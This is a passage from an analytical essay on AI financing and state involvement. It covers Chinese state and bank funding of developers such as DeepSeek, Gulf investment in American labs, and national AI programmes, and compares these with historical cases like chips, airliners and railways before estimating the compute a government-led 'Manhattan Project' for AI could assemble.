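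American hyperscalers in the same position sold bonds. Chinese ones mostly borrow from banks, which ask for less public disclosure and like data centers as collateral. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September, outside mainland China. Borrowing at home is cheap. Tencent's long-term yuan loans carried a median rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five big American cloud companies paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Interest rates are generally lower in China, so the gap doesn't prove a subsidy. But the Chinese state owns most of the country's large banks, and it could make such loans easier or harder to get without becoming a shareholder in any developer.

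Independent developers lack a wealthy parent company and have few assets to borrow against, so they sell shares. Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, when each was losing over $10 for every dollar of revenue, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026.

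Investors have valued OpenAI at 34 times its annualized revenue, Anthropic at 21 times, Moonshot at 50 and DeepSeek at 163, according to Huxiu's article, which draws on Rhodium Group's report. Valuations this high depend on confidence that the companies can later sell shares to the public for even more. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between July and late November.

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose trading profits paid for the research. Even in the June 2026 funding round, he supplied about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan himself.

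### What the state has bought

Public investment in China usually goes through government guidance funds, pools of state capital that are supposed to draw private money into industries that officials favour. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, a national fund puts capital into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds. Private managers often run these smaller funds and choose the companies. By the end of 2024, more than two thousand guidance funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). Nearly a quarter of the capital they deployed between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a category much wider than developers of frontier models.

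Each layer in this chain adds its own conditions. Local officials often require a company to bring business back to their area, and because they change posts every three to five years, they want results before they leave. Private managers want their money back, and more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals let an investor demand repayment with interest if the company misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. A national fund may plan for twenty years, but Wang finds that the company at the end of the chain often has three to five years. That timeline suits a robot maker with a product to sell better than a lab that might need several costly training runs before it earns anything.

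Most of the Chinese state's money has gone to hardware. Since 2023, guidance funds and other government investment vehicles have supplied 47% of equity investment in Chinese AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. The government's direct share in AI cloud computing was about 30%. Private investors supplied most of the money for models and applications.

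China's national funds also put more money into chips than into AI. The third phase of the state's chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan, while the national AI fund has 60 billion. Two ministries created the AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. All of the AI fund's disclosed direct investments are in companies that develop models, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026).

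| Developer | State investor | Amount | Approximate stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June 2026 | National AI fund | 980 million yuan ($145 million) | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek, October 2026 | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and others | 28 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) | 4.7% |
| Moonshot | National AI fund | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Kling AI, the video-model business of Kuaishou | National AI fund | 1.4 billion yuan ($210 million) | 1.14% |

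The October figures for DeepSeek are calculated from the state investors' 27% share of a funding round in which all investors together bought 17.3% of the company. The national AI fund supplied only about 1 billion yuan of the state investors' money. State-owned telecom, insurance and financial companies supplied the rest, in amounts of 2 billion to 8 billion yuan each. These companies might have invested because they expected to profit, because officials encouraged them, or both.

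State investors now own roughly as much of DeepSeek as OpenAI offered to give the American public. Unlike the public in that offer, they paid cash for their stake, but they gained little power over the company. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the October investors hold their shares through a partnership and have no votes. The June investors accepted a similar arrangement, except for the national AI fund, whose 0.3% stake is too small to win a vote on its own. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article on the June round, described Liang as firmly in charge.

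The Chinese state also buys AI, though Z.ai, one of its best-known suppliers, now depends less on such customers. In 2025 Z.ai got 73.7% of its revenue from installing models on clients' own computers, and those clients included government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, partly because every installation needed costly delivery and maintenance. Sales of access over the internet had grown much faster.

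Local governments subsidize computing as well. Some cities give companies vouchers towards the cost of renting chips. In late 2025, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were reportedly cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so the requirement to use Chinese chips, which steers buyers away from Nvidia, may matter more than the savings. These incentives have also encouraged waste. According to Wang, many of the data centers that local governments rushed to build after 2023 have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity.

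### Steering without owning

Chinese officials can influence AI developers without owning them. They name a priority, and local governments, banks and private investors move money towards it. By mid-2023 this had helped produce at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Competition then eliminated most of the weaker companies, and their investors took the losses. The government didn't have to guess which lab would succeed, as it would have if it had put all its funding into one national project.

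The Chinese government also has legal powers that cost it nothing. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of three board seats. That stake may well give officials more influence than a 4.7% non-voting stake in DeepSeek, so the amount of public money in a developer is a poor guide to who controls it.

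Taking over a lab would be legally and politically easier in China than in the United States. The main argument against it is that the government would get the chips, the code and the current model, but might lose the researchers it needs to build the next one. Huxiu observes that a model company's value lies mostly in the heads of a few hundred researchers, which is why banks won't accept it as collateral. After a takeover, those researchers could resign, join another Chinese lab, go abroad, or stay and work less hard. Founders elsewhere would have reason to fear losing their companies if they succeeded, and investors would have less reason to back them.

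China's treatment of its internet companies in 2021 partly supports this worry. Regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan and removed the ride-hailing company DiDi from app stores. By 2024, venture capital fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned investors supplied 82% of new commitments. Wang also blames American investment rules and Chinese restrictions on savings products, so the crackdown was only one cause. As a result, the state had to replace much of the private money that had left.

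The fear of losing talent may not always restrain governments. Officials can make it harder for researchers to leave, and in 2025 they reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Some researchers might prefer a well-funded national laboratory to a startup that can't get chips. A government that believed it was close to war would probably accept losing some researchers, so this fear is a better reason to expect restraint in ordinary competition than in a crisis.

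None of these arrangements meets the test for a government-led project, because there is no sign that officials decide when DeepSeek or Moonshot starts or stops training. The other half of the test is whether the government acquires the finished model. Chinese officials can download an open-weight model, but that doesn't let them decide whether to deploy it, because everyone else can download it too.

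### Does low revenue bring in the state sooner?

One reason to expect rising training costs to lead to state-backed racing is that the bills are large compared with what Chinese developers have raised. DeepSeek's $15.8 billion October funding round was one of the largest any Chinese developer has held, but it would cover less than five months of Anthropic's compute spending, which is now nearly $40 billion a year. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms’ AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that Moody's, a credit-rating company, also considers Chinese cloud companies less financially flexible than American ones.

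A shortage of chips has partly hidden the shortage of money in China. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, not because it couldn't pay for them. In 2026 Chinese chip production rose, Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy, and spending rose sharply. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's report, expects finance to matter more than chips in the long run. If so, looser American export controls could make Chinese developers turn to their government sooner, since more chips would be available than they could pay for. The US government moved in the other direction in November, acting to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

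Wang disagrees that money is the main constraint. She thinks that Chinese AI companies mostly lack customers, because so many of them sell similar products at home, and that how far they grow will depend on foreign buyers. The two constraints are linked, since a developer with more customers would find it easier to raise money. Some developers are finding customers. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose about twentyfold between January and August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). More than half of Moonshot's revenue now comes from abroad.

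As followers, Chinese developers also need less money. They spend a fraction of what the leaders do and can learn from the leaders' models. A developer that gives up on training the largest models doesn't need a government to pay for them.

DeepSeek's October round can support either view. State investors joined just as the company needed much more money and the stock market was falling. But the price was about 76% higher than in June, and DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. Without any state money, it would still have raised 77 billion yuan, 50% more than in June, so the state was not rescuing an unpopular deal.

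Low revenue probably makes Chinese developers more likely than American ones to need public money in a slump, but it is less clear whether they would get it. Rhodium Group expects the government to keep concentrating on chips, which every developer can use, rather than on individual labs, even if it becomes more aggressive. If share prices stay low, the next funding rounds will be informative, particularly if state investors have to supply most of the money at a lower valuation.

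### Gulf money in American developers

Gulf governments have invested state money in the leading American AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of the first investors in OpenAI's Stargate data center project. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI.

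These shares entitle their owners to part of any profit or rise in value. Like other small stakes, they bring very little control, and some carry no votes. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, a unit of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. American officials can also block or put conditions on foreign investments that would give access to sensitive technology.

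An investor without votes can still have influence if the company expects to need more money from it. In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, Dario Amodei wrote that the Middle East had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He disliked enriching authoritarian governments and worried about the leverage they would gain, but he thought Anthropic could limit the danger by accepting purely financial investments. Rising costs were then pushing a leading developer towards foreign state money. Anthropic's record share offering has since made it less dependent on any single investor.

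The Gulf states are also building data centers at home. The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 is building a one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE for OpenAI, on a campus planned for five gigawatts. The United Arab Emirates could interrupt the work because it controls the land and electricity there, but the United States controls the supply of chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

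The shares and data centers do not make the Emirates or Saudi Arabia competitors at the frontier. Both countries' own models, such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon, are well behind the American and Chinese leaders. Gulf funds would matter most to the forecast in a slump, when they could keep an American developer going after private investors had given up. The developer would then survive on state money without the American government paying or gaining any control. Low oil prices or a regional war could instead make the funds sell their shares.

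### Public programmes elsewhere

In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Five would have the computing power of 1.25 million Nvidia H100s, assuming each chip did the work of two and a half H100s. Colossus 2 alone already has the equivalent of about 1.5 million. Companies, universities and public bodies would share the gigafactories, so no single developer could use all their computing power for one model.

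Asian governments have mostly backed domestic models. In late 2025, Japan was reportedly planning to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new company involving SoftBank and the AI firm Preferred Networks. South Korea pledged 530 billion won to five teams in 2025 and planned to drop the weakest in stages. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because Naver had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen. India approved 103.7 billion rupees over five years in 2024, much of it for chips that startups and researchers can use at a subsidized price.

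The table compares these budgets with Anthropic's compute spending, at $40 billion a year:

| Programme | Whole budget, approximately | Anthropic spends this in |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactory fund | $23 billion | 7 months |
| China's national AI fund | $9 billion | 12 weeks |
| Japan's domestic model | $6.4 billion | 8 weeks |
| India's AI mission | $1.25 billion | 11 days |
| South Korea's five teams | $390 million | 4 days |

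None of these public budgets could pay to compete at the frontier. Comparing them with Anthropic's spending is somewhat unfair to the governments, because they expect companies to add their own money and part of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers. But most of the budgets cover several years, during which Anthropic's spending will probably keep growing.

A Korean or Indian model may have other benefits, such as handling local languages better, keeping government data at home and giving the country a fallback if Washington cuts off access, as it briefly did with Fable 5. Europe's leading developer, Mistral, still relies mainly on companies for funding. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, with the French state investment bank Bpifrance among the smaller investors.

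### A joint project of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, proposes that middle powers build advanced AI together. Middle powers here are countries with strong economies and good researchers but no developer at the frontier. Pooling money, computing power and staff could make them less dependent on American and Chinese companies and give them a say in how at least one advanced system is built.

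Cost is the obvious difficulty. The European, Japanese, Indian and South Korean budgets add up to about $31 billion, or some nine months of Anthropic's compute spending, and most of that money is already set aside for other purposes. To match Anthropic's current spending, a project would need $40 billion every year, about 25 times the yearly budget of CERN, the European physics laboratory that is often the model for such proposals.

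The governments concerned could afford this, since $40 billion is 0.2% of the around $20 trillion that the European Union's economy alone produces each year. They would find it harder to agree on where to build the data centers and to get the chips, which American companies design and Washington can stop them from exporting. A cheaper version could aim to stay several months behind the leaders, as Chinese developers do.

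Members would also have to decide who could halt a training run and who would receive the finished model. If the member governments kept those decisions for themselves, the joint project would be government-led under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test. Disputes among them could then cause delays that a company with one chief executive would avoid. But the need for agreement would also make it harder for any one member to use the model against the others.

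## Did states take over earlier technologies that became too costly for companies?

Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave their forecasters data on 35 past American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb. According to *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, the government led many of these projects, most often through a consortium or a contract with a company. But it did not nationalize a company's project midway through in any of them.

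### One dataset, five answers

Anderson-Samways and Delaney counted an innovation as government-led if officials controlled its development and acquired the result, the same test used for AI projects. They sorted the cases into five classes, each of which resembles advanced AI in one way.

| Class | Source of the cases | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | A 2005 book's list of inventions that spread through the whole economy | 40% |
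| Ambitious science and engineering projects | A 2021 list of difficult technologies that a serious field was trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | A 2014 list of technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | A database of projects, limited to those that cost over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Past AI developments | Historically significant American models with more than 1,000 citations | 23% |

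Someone who sees frontier AI as a megaproject would start from a 78% chance of a government-led project, while someone who sees it as the next in a line of AI models would start from 23%. Frontier AI arguably belongs in all five classes. The forecasters could weight the classes themselves in an online tool, which used a simple regression to estimate the effect of each class. With equal weights, the tool gave a 59% chance, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

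High cost doesn't explain why governments were in charge of some of the megaprojects, even though the megaprojects seem to support the cost forecast best. Governments started some very expensive projects that no company wanted at any price. Apollo, for example, had no customer except the government.

The threshold of 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion today, and Anthropic already spends almost $40 billion a year on compute. If the 78% figure means seven of nine projects, counting Anthropic as a tenth, private project would lower it to 70%.

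The dataset also leaves out technologies that several countries developed, such as railways, electricity and the automobile. That makes sense for a study of the US government, but it removes some of the best-known cases of private investment.

*Will the US government control the first AGI* tested the effect of cost directly, using an earlier dataset by Anderson-Samways. It counted a technology as high-cost if its developer spent a share of the economy equal to more than $1 billion today. The US government had controlled 3 of 8 high-cost technologies (38%) and 4.7 of 19.5 cheaper ones (24%). The counts include fractions because some technologies had several developers. If the government had controlled two of the eight instead of three, the high-cost share would have been 25%, almost the same as for cheaper technologies.

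The same essay found a slightly larger difference between wartime (35%, including the Cold War) and peacetime (19%). The effects of cost and war are hard to separate because governments do much of their most expensive research during conflicts.

Both datasets mostly show who led the original invention. Frontier AI developers are at a later stage, with products on sale and costs still rising. Chip factories, airliners, railways and telecoms networks all went through that stage.

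### Chip factories

In 1962, the American military bought nearly all the integrated circuits sold in the United States. By 1968 its share had fallen to about 37%, because computer makers and other companies had become customers. The American chip industry's trade association attributes the country's lead partly to early government research funding and to later spending by large manufacturers (SIA, 2021).

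Each generation of chips has smaller transistors and needs a more expensive factory. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted how many companies had kept up:

| Transistor size | Year of first mass production | Chipmakers able or planning to make it, as of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nanometres or smaller | 1999 | 94 |
| 90 or smaller | 2003 | 48 |
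| 32 or smaller | 2009 | 20 |
| 16 or smaller | 2014 | 12 |
| 5 or smaller | 2020 | 3 |

The three were Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel. A leading factory then cost more than $10 billion. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* lists the same three as the only companies still competing to make the most advanced processors.

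This is the second step of the AI forecast, and it happened without the third. Between 2014 and 2018, state subsidies came to only about 1% to 3% of revenue at each of the three leading chipmakers, according to Khan and Flynn. At SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, they came to over 40%, but SMIC was still about five years behind in 2020. GlobalFoundries, owned by an Abu Dhabi government fund, still gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because they would have cost too much.

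However, states were involved at the beginning. Taiwan's government supplied about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, when the island had no large chip industry to rescue. That year, fourteen American companies formed a research consortium called Sematech to compete with Japanese chipmakers, which had benefited from a government research programme. The Pentagon paid about $100 million a year, roughly half of Sematech's cost, until 1996.

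Large American subsidies did not return until the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for chip factories. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces the law to supply-chain failures during the pandemic and to rivalry with China. Rising factory costs had helped move production to Asia, but officials acted when they began to fear losing their supply of chips.

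Intel's 2025 share deal with the government comes closest to the forecast for AI, but even Intel got little public money compared with its own spending. Intel put total government investment at $11.1 billion, including earlier grants, while its own capital spending was $108 billion over five years.

Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that the government pushed for its stake in Intel. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), officials had put most of Intel's promised grants on hold. A government lawyer then offered to release $8.9 billion in return for about a tenth of the company, and warned that refusing "will have consequences". The board found the terms unattractive but accepted them within days. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms.

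If the papers are right, Intel's dependence on grants gave officials leverage over it. A developer that relied on public money for its data centers could face a similar demand.

### Large airliners

Airliners are the example that best supports the forecast. Developing a new model can cost more than the company is worth, and the company recovers the money over decades, if at all. Three American companies, Boeing, Douglas and Convair, were selling large jets around 1960. Convair stopped in the early 1960s after heavy losses. Lockheed entered the market in 1972 and left in the 1980s. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, Douglas's successor, in 1997.

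European makers were smaller, and their governments lent them money to develop aircraft. French and German companies set up Airbus in 1970. A Spanish partner joined in 1971 and a British one in 1979. The partner governments provided "launch aid", a loan that the maker repays with a levy on each aircraft it sells. If an aircraft costs €9 billion to develop and governments lend €3 billion of that, to be repaid over 500 sales, the levy is €6 million per aircraft before interest. If only 250 sell, the governments lose half their money. Airbus stopped making the A380, its largest airliner, in 2021 after building 251.

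Launch aid to Airbus let European governments share the risk of new aircraft without designing them. The United States put this subsidised financing at $18 billion between 1968 and 2006. In 2011, a World Trade Organization panel found that Boeing had also received at least $5.3 billion in subsidies, much of it for research by NASA and the Pentagon. The US Export-Import Bank also guarantees loans to foreign airlines that buy Boeing aircraft, and in 2012 these guarantees made up about four-fifths of all its loan guarantees.

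Military work had helped Boeing from the beginning. In 1952 it risked $16 million of its own money on a jet prototype, which led to both the 707 airliner and an Air Force tanker. The Air Force bought more than 700 of the tankers.

Airlines also paid early. Pan Am ordered twenty-five 747s for $525 million in 1966, years before the plane's first flight, and owed part of the price before delivery. Boeing still came close to bankruptcy, but the government didn't take it over. Its workforce around Seattle fell from over 100,000 in 1967 to under 39,000 in 1971.

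**The race to build supersonic airliners was state-backed.** Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. The next year, President Kennedy announced an American competitor, with the government paying most of the development cost. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after about $1 billion of spending, because of the cost, the noise and doubts about demand. Britain and France kept going, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. One side of a state-backed race can therefore drop out while the other continues.

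Rolls-Royce shows how rising development costs can end in nationalization. It had agreed to supply the engine for Lockheed's new airliner at a fixed price. Development costs rose to about £170 million, and each engine would have cost more to make than Lockheed had agreed to pay. The company went bankrupt in February 1971. Within weeks, Britain's Conservative government nationalized its aircraft engine business, which also supplied the Royal Air Force. The business remained state-owned until 1987.

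Lockheed now had an airliner without an engine supplier, and its banks wanted protection. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of new loans, and the Senate passed the measure by a single vote. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the Treasury profited from the guarantee fees. Only the British government took control, because it had to keep the engine factories open, whereas American banks would still lend to Lockheed with a guarantee.

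### Railways and telecoms

Railway companies spent more, relative to the size of the economy, than AI companies do now. In the United States, their capital spending peaked at 6% of GDP in 1870, according to the investor Tunguz. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, a little over 2% of American GDP, although some of that money will be spent abroad or on things other than AI.

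Private investors paid for almost all of Britain's railway construction. Parliament passed 263 railway acts in 1846, for lines totalling 9,500 miles, but companies never built about a third of those lines. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Stronger companies bought weaker ones, and trains kept running on the finished lines.

American railways had more public help. The federal government gave them about 130 million acres of land and lent around $65 million in bonds to the builders of the first transcontinental line. The government still let investors take the losses. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them under private ownership.

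Governments did take over railways long after they were built, but because of war or declining income rather than rising construction costs. The US government ran them from 1917 to 1920 because wartime traffic had jammed the network. Britain nationalized its railways in 1948, a century after the boom. In 1976, the US government combined several bankrupt north-eastern railways into a public company, Conrail. It put in about $7 billion and sold Conrail in 1987 for less than $2 billion.

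The telecoms boom was faster. After a 1996 law opened up competition, American companies invested more than $500 billion in about five years, mostly with borrowed money. By 2002, well under a tenth of the new optical fibre was in use and more than twenty companies had gone bankrupt. The largest, WorldCom, had about $107 billion of assets on its books. It came out of bankruptcy as MCI, which Verizon bought for about $8.5 billion. In both booms, investors built far ahead of demand, and the next owners bought the networks cheaply.

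Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A company owned by the Singaporean state later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. American officials had objected to an earlier plan that included a Hong Kong buyer. They approved the Singaporean one only with security conditions on the American part of the network, and so gained a say over a strategic asset without paying for it.

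The French state already owned a majority of France Télécom when it promised the company €9 billion. France Télécom had about €68 billion of debt by the end of 2002. This fits the worry that a government with a large stake in an AI developer would be reluctant to let it fail.

### What separated the outcomes

| Technology | Did customers commit early? | Was the military first? | Did a rival state subsidise its own firms? | What the state did |
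|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | No private market | Yes | Officials feared a German bomb | Ran the project from the start |
| Chips | Yes | As the first large buyer | Japan, then China | Research money, later grants and a stake in Intel |
| Airliners | Yes, with deposits | Partly | Yes, on both sides | Loans and guarantees, and one nationalization |
| Railways | Mostly no | No | Not an important motive in Britain or America | Takeovers much later |
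| 1990s telecoms | Mostly no | No | No | Mostly let companies fail |
| Frontier AI | Yes | No, but military use is growing | China, on a small scale | Purchases, permits and release restrictions |

Early customers helped companies survive, but a lack of them didn't lead to state ownership. Railways and telecoms companies had too few customers, and their lenders and competitors took over the assets.

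Early military involvement affected who started a technology more than who ended up with it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect analogue. The internet moved from government to companies, the opposite of the shift forecast for AI. The Pentagon paid for its forerunner in 1969, and by 1995 commercial networks had replaced the government's main one.

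A subsidised foreign rival is the best predictor of public funding in these cases. Such rivals help explain the funding of Sematech, the American supersonic airliner and much of the CHIPS Act. But governments usually left companies in charge of the work they supported, and often took years to respond. The CHIPS Act came eight years after China set up its national chip fund in 2014.

In most of the takeovers, the government feared that essential work would stop. Britain needed aircraft engines, and the United States needed freight trains to keep running. But fibre networks kept working when their owners went bankrupt, so officials had little reason to take them over.

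### Where frontier AI stands

Frontier AI has the paying customers that railways and telecoms lacked, but developers have made commitments based on much larger sales, so a telecoms-style bust remains possible. China's state investors hold only about 5% of DeepSeek, which is far less support than European governments gave Airbus.

If a leading developer went bankrupt, its existing models could probably stay on sale, because they earn more than they cost to run. Training the next model is the work most likely to stop. A government would then have Britain's reason for taking over Rolls-Royce only if it thought it needed the next model and no other company could supply it.

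The comparison with railways and telecoms is weakest on how long the assets keep their value after a bust. Track and fibre last for decades, so the next owners could wait for demand to catch up, but AI chips lose more than a quarter of their value each year. A buyer who waited five years would have a building, a grid connection and old servers. Private buyers would therefore have to act quickly, and a government that wanted to preserve a developer's computing power would have little time to see whether any came forward.

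AI also poses a danger that airliners and fibre did not, so a government may want to stop a model because of what it can do. The American government did with Fable 5, when its developer was growing fast and had plenty of investors. Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style international governance might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. In that case, high costs would matter because they make a technology easier for states to control, even if companies can still afford it.

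## Could a government outspend the companies?

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power such a project could assemble. They assumed it would have ample money and political support, but they didn't predict that it would happen.

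### From a share of GDP to a training run

The two usual yardsticks are the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Their size today depends a great deal on how one converts the old budgets. Berg and Ho used each programme's share of the economy in its peak year, while TechRadar gives the cost of each whole programme after inflation:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.8% |
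| The same share of GDP in 2025 | $122 billion | $244 billion |
| Whole programme, adjusted for inflation | $36 billion | $250–300 billion |

By the last measure, Anthropic already spends more on compute each year than the entire bomb project cost. The GDP shares are a better guide to what a determined government might pay, because the economy has grown so much since then. The Apollo share is slightly too high because it includes all of NASA's spending.

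Berg and Ho supposed that the government spent $244 billion a year for three years and put 80% of it into hardware. At the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, a dollar bought 22 billion operations per second, and they expected that to improve by 30% a year. All the chips together could then perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second, as many as 17 million H100s. A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips reach perhaps 40% of their top speed in practice, but calculating with shorter, less precise numbers doubles that speed. The run would therefore take

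1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Their second method left out the government's budget. They projected that Nvidia would sell about $230 billion worth of chips a year in the United States anyway, and assumed that one project got nearly all of them. That project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, lies between the two methods' results. It is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times that of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists.

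The two budgets are nearly the same size, so even in July 2025 the project's advantage came mainly from putting everyone's chips into one training run, and much less from the government having more money than the companies.

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. That estimate looks too low. They reasonably allowed for chips becoming more efficient, but they also seem to have cut the power by 60% because the chips would run at 40% of top speed. A chip running at that speed still draws most of its full power. Estimates based on newer sites are higher. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. At that ratio, 27 million would need 17 gigawatts, or 12 gigawatts at the ratio planned for Meta's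 Hyperion in 2028.

Berg and Ho thought the government could find 7.4 gigawatts by giving the project first claim on power from gas plants already due to open in 2027. They considered a single site because that is the hardest case. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks will have only about 2.3 gigawatts when Microsoft finishes it in 2028, so a real project would probably spread the training run over many sites.

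### The companies have passed Apollo

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, about six times the Manhattan figure and three times the Apollo figure.

The comparison somewhat favors the companies, because their capex is worldwide and not all of it is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) counts only data center construction, computers and networking equipment for AI inside the United States. He estimates that these made up about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as Apollo at its peak. The four companies' capex then rose by more than half in two quarters. If American AI investment grew as fast, it passed 1.2% of GDP by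 the autumn.

The gap will probably widen. Analysts expect the hyperscalers' capex to equal roughly 3% of American GDP each year from 2027 to 2029 (Slok, 2026, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*). An Apollo-sized budget would be about a quarter of that.

A government could give its project more compute than any single rival has without outspending the whole industry. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, and Anthropic's spending is running at almost $40 billion a year. These figures aren't directly comparable to the $244 billion because the two developers mostly rent their compute, while the government in Berg and Ho's example buys its hardware outright. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $244 billion would build about 6.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the 5 to 6 gigawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have by the end of 2026, according to outside forecasts Epoch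 AI cited in May.

One year of Apollo-sized spending would therefore buy computing capacity roughly equal to OpenAI's, available about two years after the money arrived. OpenAI forecasts that it will have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. The government would have to spend at the Apollo level for several years to overtake the leading company, unless it took over existing capacity.

### Pooling the chips

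A government could take over existing computing capacity much faster than it could build more. Berg and Ho estimated that merging the country's computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if the government added no power plants. They thought training runs would then reach a given size about a year sooner.

Newer data suggest a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. Its middle estimates were 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together they were using 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million.

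The table shows what these chips could do if they all worked on one 100-day run, using Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed:

| Chips in the run | H100 equivalents | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10^28 | 24 times |
| All five developers' | 6.1 million | 4.2 × 10^28 | 84 times |
| Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 2 × 10^29 | 400 times |

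So OpenAI could have trained a model with over twenty times Grok 4's compute without merging with anyone, but only by switching off ChatGPT and stopping all its other research for more than three months. No company would choose that, but a government could order it and pay for the lost sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of $105 billion a year, so 100 days without customers would cost them about $29 billion, plus later sales to customers who never came back.

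If the five developers' combined compute triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, it will reach 27 million H100 equivalents in the spring of 2027. A government that could commandeer all of it might then match Berg and Ho's schedule without an Apollo-sized budget. This is an upper limit, because the chips come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, need different software, and are spread across dozens of sites.

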